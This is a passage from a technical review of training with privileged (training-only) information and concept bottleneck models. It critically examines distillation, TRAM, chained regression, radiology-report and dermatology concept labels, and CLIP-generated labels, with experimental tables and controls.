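| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 5,000 | not run | not run | 97% | 97% |

The gain is large at 200 examples, but it disappears by 2,000 in the first simulation and by 5,000 in the second. This is consistent with Vapnik and Izmailov, who claimed that a student needs fewer examples with a teacher, not that a teacher raises the limit of what the student can learn. The privileged facts were also nearly perfect, since they revealed either each example's exact distance from the boundary or which features determined it. Provodin and colleagues think facts this good are improbable in practice.

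The gain on handwritten digits depended on when training stopped. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained the student on 300 or 500 digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with the full-size images as privileged information, and stopped after 50 passes through the data (*epochs*). Provodin and colleagues found the same gain at around 50 epochs, but it quickly disappeared when they trained all the models longer. The comparison at 50 epochs also favored the student, because its teacher had already trained for 50 epochs.

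Another experiment, on predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, contained a programming error. The code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature instead of using the temperature to soften them, so a higher temperature pushed them toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher's predictions with zeros, they got the best student, so the teacher's knowledge can't explain the reported improvement.

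### A two-headed network with its privileged input set to zero

*Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) introduced TRAM, a method for training on labels that are sometimes wrong. A TRAM network computes features $\phi(x)$ from the input and shares them between two prediction heads. The privileged head also receives the privileged facts $x^*$, such as the annotator's identity, while the ordinary head receives only $\phi(x)$. Both heads learn to predict the recorded label, but only the privileged head's errors change $\phi$. The idea is that the privileged head can use the annotator's identity to predict a careless annotator's wrong labels, so the shared features don't have to change to fit them. The deployed model keeps the shared features and the ordinary head.

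The paper illustrated this with a simulation in which 30% of the labels come from an annotator who answers at random:

$$y = (1-z)\sin(2\pi x) + z\,v + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a random answer and 0 otherwise, $v$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a little extra noise. TRAM, with $z$ as its privileged fact, fitted the average label almost perfectly, while an ordinary network did not. When Provodin and colleagues trained both networks for longer, both arrived at the average label, $0.7\sin(2\pi x)$. The true curve is $\sin(2\pi x)$, so TRAM had not removed the effect of the random answers.

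TRAM learned faster. To test whether $z$ was the reason, Provodin and colleagues replaced it with zeros, and the results were identical. In this simulation, the faster learning came from the architecture, not from knowing which labels were random.

### Four real datasets

Provodin and colleagues then compared an ordinary model, TRAM and a distilled student on four real datasets. They trained two-layer networks on 70% of the records and averaged the results over ten runs. The teacher also received the privileged facts at test time. The scores for shoppers and heart disease are AUCs, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The scores for the other two datasets are percentages of correct answers.

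| Dataset and privileged facts | Ordinary model | TRAM | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers (clicks, items added to cart) | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease (age, income and similar facts) | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids (some of the recorded properties) | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking (some of the medical data) | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

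Neither method beat the ordinary model by more than the variation between runs, and TRAM was clearly worse on smoking and drinking. The distilled students' predicted probabilities were slightly better on three datasets, but these differences were also within the variation between runs.

The teacher's lead shows that the privileged facts are informative. On repeat buyers, for example, clicks and items added to the cart raise the score by ten points. But the teacher also had the ordinary features, so with this much data its lead mostly measures what the privileged facts reveal about the answer beyond those features. A deployed model can't use that information for a new shopper, however well it was trained. In the extreme case, the privileged fact is the answer itself, so the teacher is always right but its predictions add nothing to the training labels. By contrast, a pathologist's report that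 only describes the image would give the teacher no lead with unlimited data, but it could help a great deal when there are few images.

A large lead is therefore a poor guide to how much a student could gain. These four datasets are also a hard test for privileged information. Three of them have about 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 records, far more than Lopez-Paz and colleagues intended their method for. For asteroids and for smoking and drinking, the privileged facts were some of the original columns, and Vapnik and Izmailov would say that a good teacher chooses facts more carefully. Provodin and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out knowledge transfer. They tested two methods on small networks with moderate to large amounts of data, and conclude that existing methods are not effective in realistic settings of this kind.

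### Facts that lie between the input and the answer

Privileged facts are more promising when they are an intermediate step between the input and the answer. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) predicted a later outcome $Y$ from initial measurements $X_1$, using training data that also included the measurements $X_2, \ldots, X_T$ taken in between. Their method fits one linear regression from $X_1$ to $X_2$, another from $X_2$ to $X_3$, and so on up to $Y$, then chains them so that the deployed model needs only $X_1$. With a single intermediate step, this is a linear CBM under independent training, with $X_2$ as the concepts.

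They prove that, on average over datasets of the same size, this method is never worse than ordinary least squares, which predicts $Y$ directly from $X_1$. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the estimated effect of $X_1$ on $Y$, the mean squared errors satisfy

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\theta_{\text{chained}}) = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat\theta_{\text{direct}}) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{direct}} \mid \hat\theta_{\text{chained}})\big],$$

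and a variance can't be negative. The proof assumes linear relationships, normally distributed noise, and that each stage affects later ones only through the next stage. Unlike Koh and colleagues' linear analysis, it doesn't need a separate dataset for each regression or a number of examples that approaches infinity.

A one-dimensional example shows when the gain is largest. Let the input $X_1$ have variance 1, let the training-only fact $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and let the outcome $Y$ be $X_2$ plus noise of variance 1. In large samples, chaining reduces the excess error by a fraction $s/(1+s)^2$. The reduction is zero at $s = 0$, where $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. It is 8% at $s = 0.1$, peaks at 25% at $s = 1$, and falls back to 8% at $s = 10$, where $X_1$ predicts $X_2$ poorly. So a fact that the input only partly determines can be the most useful one to train on, although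 the deployed model will still lack the part that the input does not determine.

Provodin and colleagues analyze the opposite case, in which the privileged facts affect the answer but are unrelated to the input. A teacher learns to predict the answer from both the input and the privileged facts, and a student then learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions from the input alone. According to their formula, this slightly increases the student's error, because the student can't learn anything about the privileged facts from the input and the teacher has more coefficients to estimate. With 10 ordinary features, 10 privileged ones, 100 examples and equal contributions from the privileged facts and the noise, the increase is about 6%.

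Chaining can also introduce bias if the model has the wrong form. Karlsson and colleagues give the example $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = \sqrt{X_2} + \varepsilon$, with $X_1$ positive. $Y$ depends linearly on $X_1$, but neither of the two steps is linear, so fitting a linear regression to each step gives biased predictions, while direct linear regression does not. On real data about air pollution and two groups of patients, their method was generally better than direct regression, particularly with few examples, but was worse in some cases. *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022) extends the approach to nonlinear models, where the intermediate measurements can likewise "only benefit learning, and not inference".

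### Facts about which labels are wrong

In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues found that TRAM can produce large gains in accuracy when many training labels are wrong. They trained it on photographs relabeled by people or, for ImageNet-PI, by other neural networks. The privileged facts described the labeling, such as who the annotator was, how long they took, or how confident the network was. The researchers chose versions of the datasets with many label errors and measured accuracy against the correct labels.

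| Dataset | Training labels that are correct | Ordinary model | TRAM, real facts | TRAM, real facts plus random numbers | TRAM, training label as the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 35.4% | 55.0% | 64.9% | 66.8% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10N | 59.8% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | 60.4% | 59.7% | 61.1% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-PI | 16.2% | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 41.0% |

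The real training-only facts helped on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, which record them for each label. They didn't help on the other two datasets, which give only averages over batches of images and so can't show which labels are suspect.

The last column shows what happens when a privileged fact reveals too much. If the privileged head receives the training label, it can copy that label, leaving no errors for the shared features to learn from. The facts that worked best revealed the label only when it was wrong. The privileged head could then memorize the wrong labels without using the image, and the shared features learned mainly from the correct ones. These artificial facts raised TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10N to 89.3%, but they can't be used in practice because constructing them requires knowing which labels are wrong.

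On CIFAR-10N, the real facts alone made no difference, but adding random numbers unique to each image put TRAM 3.3 points ahead of the ordinary model. The random numbers contain no knowledge, but the privileged head can use them as an ID to memorize a wrong label. At least on this dataset, the gain therefore came from easier memorization, not from a teacher's knowledge.

This probably explains why TRAM's privileged input mattered here but not in Provodin and colleagues' simulation. Their network had one input variable and 2,500 examples, so it averaged over the random labels instead of memorizing them. Large image networks memorize wrong labels, and TRAM can limit the damage. Distillation worked no better here than in Provodin and colleagues' tests. Compared with a teacher without the privileged facts, a teacher with them produced a worse student on two of the four datasets and a slightly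 better one on the other two.

### Estimating the benefit in advance

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, from September 2026, offers a way to estimate from training data whether privileged facts could help. PAC-Bayesian theory starts from a probability distribution $\pi$ over candidate rules, chosen before seeing the data, and gives upper bounds on the error of rules drawn from an updated distribution. The central quantity is

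$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[e^{-\lambda r(h)}\big],$$

where $r(h)$ is the training error of rule $h$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily errors count. $Z$ is large when many of the candidate rules fit the data well. Let $Z^*$ be the same quantity for rules that can also use $x^*$. If $\Delta Z = \log Z^* - \log Z$ is positive, a learner that keeps the privileged facts at prediction time has a lower error bound than one that never has them.

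The paper calls this advantage the *potential* of the privileged facts, and the part that remains without them its *realization*. Let $D$ be the average rise in training error when the learned rules lose access to $x^*$. If $\Delta Z > \lambda D$, the deployed model still has a smaller bound than an ordinary one. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the paper gives stricter conditions for that.

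In one experiment, the task was to estimate the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged fact was each point's cluster. Across different amounts of overlap, with 14 datasets for each, $\Delta Z$ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement on new points. Both were larger when the clusters overlapped less and a point's position was a better guide to its cluster. The other experiment used 50 points on either side of a circular boundary, with unreliable labels near the boundary. The privileged fact was a noisy measure of each point's distance from the boundary. As that measure became noisier, $\Delta Z$ and the gain in accuracy both fell to about zero.

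These experiments are good evidence that privileged facts can help when samples are very small, and that the gain shrinks as the facts become less informative. They are weaker evidence about realization, because in both the model with privileged facts and the deployed model had the same parameters, so nothing had to be translated between them. The experiments also used an unbounded measure of error, which the theory's guarantees don't cover. In addition, $Z$ may be hard to compute for a large model.

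### A head start for a foundation model

*Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, from May 2026, reports gains at a much larger scale. It studies a tabular foundation model that detects outliers. Such models take a whole table of data and make predictions about new rows without further training. Developers train them on synthetic tables, so they know the program that generated each one, which they won't know for real tables. During training, the model receives an encoding of this program as additional inputs, and a small component learns to reconstruct these inputs from the table. The reconstruction gradually replaces the true encoding, so the finished model needs only the table.

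With this help, the model needed 900 epochs to reach the training loss that the ordinary model reached after 1,500. At those points it was also significantly more accurate on new synthetic tables. On 57 real datasets, its results after 650 epochs were not significantly different from the ordinary model's after 920 to 1,050. This is weaker evidence, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove the results are equal, and it concerns how fast the model learns rather than how good it eventually becomes. The epoch counts also exclude the roughly 24 hours spent training the encoder for the programs on one graphics processor.

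One of the paper's tests makes it less likely that the architecture alone explains the gain. When the researchers encoded the same programs with two off-the-shelf language models, one general-purpose and one specialized in code, the benefit disappeared, so extra inputs alone were not enough. The paper also proves that knowing the program lowers the best achievable error. But a deployed model has to infer the program from the table, so it can't beat the best possible predictor that uses the table alone.

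### Language models and irrelevant solutions

A recent way of training language models to solve mathematical problems also uses a privileged teacher, a copy of the model that receives a worked solution along with the problem. The student learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions without seeing the solution. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that matching the teacher directly made the student worse. The smallest of their three models fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% on 30 competition problems, and its answers became a third shorter. Their explanation is that a teacher with the solution has little need to reason at length, so the student learns to be brief even though it lacks the solution.

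They then trained the models to move *away* from the teacher's predictions. The answers became about four to six times as long, and accuracy rose by 27, 44 and 47 percentage points, to 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%. To test whether the solutions mattered, He and colleagues gave the teacher a solution to a different, randomly chosen problem. The models still reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the teacher having the right solution. The right solutions may have helped the middle model, which scored 6.7 points lower without them, but that difference amounts to two problems out of 30, and the experiment used only one random seed for training.

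*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes work in which privileged information lowered accuracy by up to 17% (relative) in models that reason at length. According to the review, a privileged fact is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, which fits TRAM's failure when its privileged fact was the label.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

These results suggest that a claim of knowledge transfer is convincing only if the ordinary model gets as much training as the student and teacher combined, and both models train until they stop improving. On the digits, a gain measured at 50 epochs disappeared with further training.

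The experiment should also include a version with a substitute for the privileged facts. A constant, such as zero, keeps the architecture but removes the facts, which is how Provodin and colleagues traced TRAM's faster learning to its design. But random numbers helped TRAM on CIFAR-10N by giving each image an ID, and a method that benefits in this way could beat the constant without transferring any knowledge. Shuffling the facts between examples guards against this, because each example still gets a distinctive and realistic set of facts, but one that belongs to a different example.

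Developers should report the gain from training-only knowledge at several sample sizes, because results at just one can make a method look more or less useful than it would be at another. An advantage of eight points at 200 examples that disappears at 2,000 could help a clinic with 200 patients but not a company with a million customers.

### What carries over to concept bottleneck models

Provodin and colleagues left out methods that train a model to predict each privileged fact. They wanted methods that work for any kind of privileged information, and a model that must predict dozens of facts, or facts that are harder to predict than the answer, is difficult to tune. A CBM is trained to predict each privileged fact, so their negative results are only indirect evidence about CBMs.

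In distillation, everything a radiologist recorded about a knee reaches the student as one softened prediction of severity. In TRAM, it reaches the deployed model only through its effect on the shared features. A CBM's encoder has to learn to predict each of the ten concept grades, so it gets much more detailed training from every x-ray. It also can't fail the way TRAM did when its privileged fact was the label, because the encoder must predict the concept labels from the image and no part of it can simply copy them. However, a CBM's answer has to pass through the concepts, a restriction that a distilled student doesn't have.

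Karlsson and colleagues' theorem and Koh and colleagues' x-ray study are therefore more relevant to CBMs than the tests of distillation and TRAM. But the x-ray study, in which the sequential CBM matched the baseline with about a quarter of the data, had no control that replaced the concept labels. A suitable control would shuffle the labels among knees with the same severity grade. This would preserve what the grade alone implies about the concepts and remove what radiologists saw in each knee. If the CBM still needed only a quarter of the data, the reduction could not have come from the readings of individual knees.

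## What the labelers could see that the model cannot

An encoder trained on readings of individual knees can learn only what the x-rays show. If a radiologist graded a knee from the x-ray the model will receive, a better network or more training data may eventually reproduce the grade, but if the grade came from a second scan, some error will remain no matter how long the encoder trains. Few datasets record what each labeler saw, so developers usually have to infer it from the labeling procedure.

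### Knee grades and the concepts that define them

For the knee labels, the model can mostly see what the labelers saw. Radiologists graded bone spurs and narrowed joints, which are visible on an x-ray, and the model receives an x-ray of the same knee. The exception is the fractional grades, which recorded changes between visits. Koh and colleagues found that the sequential model's average error on the concepts was 0.53. When they used a linear formula to predict the same concepts from the no-concept baseline, the error was 0.68. The x-rays evidently contain information about the concepts that a network does not represent linearly unless someone trains it to.

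The drawback is that the concepts partly define the answer. Radiologists use them to assign the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, so the label predictor mostly relearns a grading scheme from 1957. It could do this well even if the scheme were medically useless, just as a model that receives the autism questionnaire can reproduce the questionnaire's result. A radiologist who has already decided on "severe" might also grade the spurs to match.

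Neither effect involves a fact missing at deployment, but the result may not hold for tasks where the concepts don't define the answer. Predicting which patients will need a knee replacement within five years would be a harder test, because radiologists don't compute that from the spurs.

### Reports written with the patient's file open

Hospitals have a written report for almost every scan, and a program can extract findings from the text far more cheaply than a radiologist can label images. Such a program labeled CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest x-rays. But the radiologist who writes a report often knows the patient's history and has earlier scans for comparison.

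*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much report labels differ from what the images show. It used two sets of labels for the same 500 chest x-ray studies. For the first set, five radiologists looked at the images without the report or the patient's records, and a majority vote decided the label for each condition. For the second, a radiologist read only the summary section of each report.

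To compare the two sets, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters for rare conditions. Two labelers who each answer "yes" for a random 10% of patients agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is 0. Across eight labels, the average kappa between images and reports was only 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how Jain and colleagues counted the word "uncertain".

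| Finding | Kappa | Most common mismatch, out of 500 | Suggested reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 0.51–0.61 | 65 in the report only | Earlier scans; different thresholds |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.34–0.49 | 49 in the report only | Earlier scans; clinical context |
| Enlarged heart | 0.29–0.34 | 101 in the image only | Often left out of intensive-care reports |
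| Lung opacity | 0.40–0.41 | 100 in the image only | Labeling rules; little clinical relevance |
| Widened center of the chest | −0.05–0.10 | 223 in the image only | Labeling rules |

The effusion and edema cases show the effect of missing facts. In one, the report notes "decreased pulmonary edema", a comparison with an earlier scan, so the report label is positive. The radiologists who saw only the new image marked edema as absent. An encoder trained on the report label therefore has to find edema that specialists could not see in the same image.

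In the larger mismatches, the image instead shows a finding that the report label lacks. In intensive care, where patients have one x-ray after another, a radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. The labeling rules added to these mismatches by telling the report reader to mark only the most specific condition. So the low kappas are good evidence that report labels are poor substitutes for image labels, but unavailable facts account for only part of the disagreement.

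*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) found a similar mixture in 1,000 chest x-ray studies. The report reader marked an abnormality where the image reader found none in 194 studies, and the reverse happened in 239. Reports mentioned an enlarged heart in 37 studies, while image readers saw one in 121. Consolidation, a patch of lung filled with something other than air, was marked more often from the reports than from the images (257 cases against 143), and image readers confirmed only 36% of the cases marked from reports. Olatunji and colleagues attribute most of the overall disagreement to radiologists leaving out findings that didn't matter for the patient's care, including findings unchanged since the previous scan.

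Omissions of this kind can also mislead a concept encoder. If intensive-care reports rarely mention enlarged hearts, the encoder could learn to treat tubes and monitoring leads in the image as evidence that the heart is not enlarged. The image contains all the information, but the label depends on what the report's writer thought was worth mentioning.

Jain and colleagues also tried to repair the labels by training a language model to read a report and output what a vision model had detected in the corresponding x-ray. Its labels agreed with those of the image-only radiologists better than a radiologist's labels from the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1 score (a measure of agreement on positive cases that runs from 0 to 1). This makes sense because a vision model that receives one x-ray can't supply facts from an earlier one. However, the repaired labels inherit the vision model's mistakes.

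Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that people asked to judge only an AI system's response may judge the whole conversation. A model that receives only the response would then have to predict a label that depends partly on the user's question.

### Two photographs of the same mole

Dermatologists can examine a mole with the naked eye or through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures below the skin's surface. Researchers often use the Derm7pt dataset for CBMs in dermatology. Each of its 1,011 cases includes an ordinary clinical photograph, a dermoscopic image, a diagnosis and labels for a seven-point melanoma checklist. The checklist covers features such as streaks, the pattern of pigment and a hazy "blue-whitish veil".

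Kawahara (2019), in *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls the seven items "dermoscopic criteria", which suggests they were recorded from the dermoscopic image. But the cases come from a teaching atlas that also has clinical data and biopsy results, so its compilers may have known the diagnosis when they recorded the criteria. If so, the labels could reflect the diagnosis as well as the image.

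Suppose a developer trains a CBM on these labels for a phone app that will receive only ordinary photographs. A photograph may show uneven color or a ragged border, but it may not resolve the fine network of pigment that a dermatoscope reveals. The encoder will still output a score for "atypical pigment network", but it has to base that score on visible features that tend to accompany such a network. Many of those features are themselves signs of melanoma, so the app could display what is essentially a melanoma score under the name of a structure that nobody can see in the photograph.

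Kawahara built a network that takes both images and the patient's details, and that still works when some of them are missing. But a clinical photograph doesn't contain the features that only a dermatoscope shows, so a developer should measure concept accuracy separately for each combination of inputs that the app will receive.

Even with the dermoscopic image, the checklist is difficult to predict. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs with 19 different backbone networks on filtered versions of Derm7pt, and the best reached a concept accuracy of 0.70. That may be little better than always guessing the most common value for each criterion. Based on the label counts in *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024), such guesses would be right 69% of the time, averaged over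 four of the seven criteria in the full dataset. Dermatologists define these criteria by what they see through a dermatoscope, so the low accuracy is more likely due to hard concepts, noisy labels or too small a training set than to information missing from the image.

Nápoles and colleagues also derive a ceiling on accuracy. They sort the 1,011 cases by their recorded criteria, which gives 305 different profiles. In 255 of these, covering 705 images, the cases are either all melanomas or all something else. The other 50 profiles mix the two, and a rule that receives only the criteria can get at most 226 of their 306 images right. The ceiling is therefore

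$$\frac{705 + 226}{1011} = 92.1\%.$$

Their conclusion that no CBM with yes-or-no (or other categorical) concepts can exceed this figure on the dataset is too strong. The ceiling applies to accuracy with true concepts, but a deployed CBM uses predicted concepts, which can differ between two lesions with the same recorded profile. In their own example, a melanoma and a harmless growth share a profile in which every criterion is absent except for hairpin-shaped vessels, yet Nápoles and colleagues describe the melanoma's pigmentation as clearly present and irregular. If an encoder predicted irregular pigmentation for the melanoma, it would contradict the label, and that difference could let the CBM tell the two lesions apart.

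The ceiling is probably too high for new patients, even for a rule that receives the recorded criteria. It comes from choosing the best answer for each profile after seeing the diagnoses, with only about three images per profile.

### Laboratory measurements

Experimental labels, such as biopsy results or measured protein structures, have a different weakness. They are usually more reliable than someone's reading of a picture, but the input may not show what the experiment measured. For example, two laboratories could agree perfectly on a tissue marker that leaves no trace on the skin.

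It can take a long time to find out whether a model's input is enough to predict a measurement. By 2020 the program AlphaFold could predict many protein structures from sequences with close to experimental accuracy. (It also uses the sequences of related proteins, which a deployed model can look up.) For many proteins, then, the input had contained enough information to predict the structure, though doing so had been extremely hard. But when privileged structures failed to help with one pair of protein families in Vapnik's earlier experiments, a developer might reasonably have concluded that the sequences lacked the necessary information.

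### Telling a hard concept from an absent one

The distinction can be put in terms of the best accuracy that any encoder could reach. For a yes-or-no concept, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the label is "yes" given the input $x$. The best possible concept accuracy is

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p(x),\, 1-p(x)\}\big],$$

and the error of an actual encoder with accuracy $A$ splits into two parts:

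$$1 - A = (1 - A^*) + (A^* - A).$$

Some of the encoder's error comes from information missing from the input, and the rest comes from what the encoder has failed to learn. More data and better networks can reduce only the second kind of error. For example, if a biopsy marker can be predicted from an image with at most 80% accuracy, an encoder with 70% accuracy can improve by at most ten percentage points.

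Concept accuracy alone doesn't show how much of a model's error can't be predicted from the image. That part of the error includes labelers' random mistakes as well as labels based on information the model doesn't have. Separating these two causes takes new labels from people who see different amounts of information.

In *blinded relabeling*, several qualified people label a sample of cases using only what the deployed model will receive. Jain and colleagues' five image readers are a good template. The readers should not know the diagnosis or the original labels, and should be allowed to answer "can't tell", because forcing a yes or no hides the cases that matter most here.

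Labelers should also see the input after any preprocessing. Most of the images in the atlas behind Derm7pt are 768 by 512 pixels, but the 2024 skin-lesion paper shrinks its inputs to 224 by 224, about an eighth as many pixels. A dermatologist may see a faint pigment network in the original that is lost in the smaller version. In that case, the developer removed the information and can restore it by using larger images.

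The blinded labels are most informative next to a second comparison, between people who both had the full file.

| Do labelers with the full file agree with one another? | Do blinded readers agree with them? | Does the encoder? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The concept is hard for the encoder |
| Yes | No | No | The deciding fact is probably absent from the input |
| No | No | No | The concept is vague or the labels are noisy |
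| Yes | No | Yes | The encoder uses a sign that people miss, or a shortcut |

Without the comparison between labelers who saw the full file, a developer could mistake a vague concept for an absent one, which is a real risk in dermatology. ISIC Archive's *EASY Dermoscopy Expert Agreement Study* collected 248 lesions that experts had submitted as examples of 31 dermoscopic features, eight for each, to test whether unrelated experts would recognize the same features in the same places. Because the lesions are textbook examples, experts are likely to agree on them more than on lesions from ordinary patients.

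A model can also do better than blinded readers. No biologist can tell how a protein folds by looking at its sequence, so a test with blinded readers would have led to the wrong conclusion that the sequence holds no information about structure. When an encoder outperforms the readers, a developer should find out how before trusting the result, since the encoder may have found a real sign or may be relying on the intensive-care tubes.

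*Learning curves* give evidence that doesn't depend on human eyesight. The developer trains the encoder on increasing amounts of data and checks whether concept accuracy is still rising. If the gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, then quadrupling the data halves the gap, and two measurements are enough to estimate the limit:

$$A_\infty = 2A(4n) - A(n).$$

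For example, suppose accuracy is 70% with 1,000 images and 75% with 4,000. If the gap to the limit halves each time the number of images quadruples, the estimated limit is 80%. A third measurement can test this assumption, because accuracy with 16,000 images should then be 77.5%. If it is 79% instead, the curve has a different shape and the limit may be higher. The estimate also applies only to this kind of network and these labels. Accuracy can level off because the image lacks the fact, the network is too weak or the labels contain random errors.

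Paired data such as Derm7pt allow a more direct test. A developer can train one encoder on the dermoscopic images and another on the clinical photographs, with the same labels, patients and architecture. If the dermoscopic encoder's accuracy levels off much higher, the difference comes from the image type. If both encoders stay near chance, the problem probably lies in the labels or the amount of data.

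When the model's input lacks a fact the labelers used, the blinded labels can replace the original ones, but this changes the concept from "edema" to "edema visible on this x-ray". A patient can have edema that isn't visible on the x-ray, so a doctor reading the model's output needs to know which meaning applies. The advantage is that the encoder can predict the new labels from its input, and the doctor can check the concept score against the x-ray.

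### Concept labels from AI models

An AI annotator that looks only at the model's input would seem to remove this problem altogether, and at a fraction of the cost. The best-known version comes from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method turns an existing image network into a CBM in four steps:

1. **List the concepts.** The language model GPT-3 receives the name of each class and lists its most important features, things commonly seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name and concepts that don't seem to occur in the training images.
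2. **Score the images.** CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, compares every training image $x_i$ with every concept $t_j$. The score is $P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ turn the image and the text into lists of numbers.
3. **Learn the concept layer.** The original network turns an image into features $\phi(x)$. Training finds weights $W_c$ such that each entry of $W_c\phi(x)$ rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one concept. If the match on validation images is below 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the method drops the concept.
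4. **Learn the answer.** A linear layer $W_F$ predicts the class from the concept scores, with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class so that people can read it.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the resulting model was 65.1% accurate. The original network was 70.1% accurate, but this fell to 58.3% when its last layer had to be equally sparse. On ImageNet, a model built with the same method used 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, nobody had previously built a CBM at that scale.

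GPT-3 gets the class names, but CLIP, which produces the labels, scores each image without being given its class. The score depends only on the image and the concept's name, so it can't add information about the class that the image lacks. In the notation used earlier, $I(Y;C \mid X) = 0$.

The score may not measure the named concept. For example, CLIP might give "whiskers" a high score for any picture of a cat, including one that shows only its back. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which the concept scores of label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value after researchers deleted the part of the image that contained the concept. GPT-3 and CLIP are several generations old, and a newer annotator would probably make fewer mistakes.

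### What happens when the labels are scrambled

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested how much several models depend on their concept labels. Park shuffled the labels that CLIP had generated for the CIFAR-100 training images, so that each image got the full list of labels from another image. The lists were still realistic but no longer related to the image or its class. Park then retrained every model and measured its accuracy on normal test images.

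| Model | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| CBM with yes-or-no concepts | 62.0% | 1.0% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The CBM with yes-or-no concepts fell to exactly that level, while the label-free model lost nothing.

This is possible because the label-free model's final layer computes $W_F W_c \phi(x)$, where the features $\phi(x)$ already contain enough information to recognize the class. Scrambled labels make the rows of $W_c$ meaningless as concepts, but hundreds of meaningless combinations of the features can still preserve almost all the information in them. The final layer then only has to learn weights that undo the scrambling. Rounding the scores prevents this because it discards the small differences that the final layer would need. Park likewise attributes the result to class information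 in the continuous scores, which makes it an extreme case of concept leakage.

The test is limited because Park switched off the 0.45 cutoff, which would have removed every concept when the labels were scrambled. A developer who followed the published method would therefore have noticed that something was wrong. The concepts in a normally trained label-free model have passed the cutoff and do follow CLIP's scores, so the result doesn't prove that they are meaningless. It does prove that the model's accuracy is no evidence for them, since a label-free CBM would reach about 65% on this task whether its concept labels were right or wrong.

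The test is also not evidence against AI-made labels in general, because the model with yes-or-no concepts used labels from the same source and its accuracy depended entirely on them.

### Telling the annotator the answer

Some newer methods give the annotator more help. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) uses a language model to list concepts for each class, as in the label-free method. Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects matching a text description, then searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's *true class* and reports a confidence for every match.

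Suppose "collar" is on the list for dogs but not for cats. A cat wearing a collar is labeled as having none, because the detector never checked for one. Every recorded "yes" for "collar" then belongs to a dog, so a label predictor that receives the recorded concepts can identify a dog from that "yes" alone. If no two classes shared a concept, any single detected concept would identify the class. The class-level bird labels have a similar defect. They are based on the species, and they match what annotators recorded for the individual photograph on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

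Li and Huai are mainly concerned with unreliable labels, so they discard detections below a confidence threshold. They choose the threshold on a separate set of images so that three average losses stay below limits set by the user, and they prove that this also holds on average for new images of the same kind. The losses measure whether the chosen concepts fit the image better than those of other classes, cover the class's list and avoid repetition. None of them compares a label with a person's judgment of the same picture, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that a labeled collar is actually there. The threshold also can't catch the cat's collar, because there is no detection of it to filter.

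For everyday photographs, the class name mostly doesn't recreate the problem of missing facts, because a good classifier can tell a cat from a dog, so the label contains little that the image lacks. But the class name does change the meaning of the concept, which is now "collar on a dog". An encoder that learns this concept well has to recognize the dog first, so the model's explanation runs backward from the answer to the concept.

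In medicine, the class name may be a biopsy result. Human and automated annotators alike are more likely to label ambiguous streaks as irregular if they know that a lesion is a melanoma and look only for signs of melanoma. The label then contains part of a biopsy result that no new patient will have.

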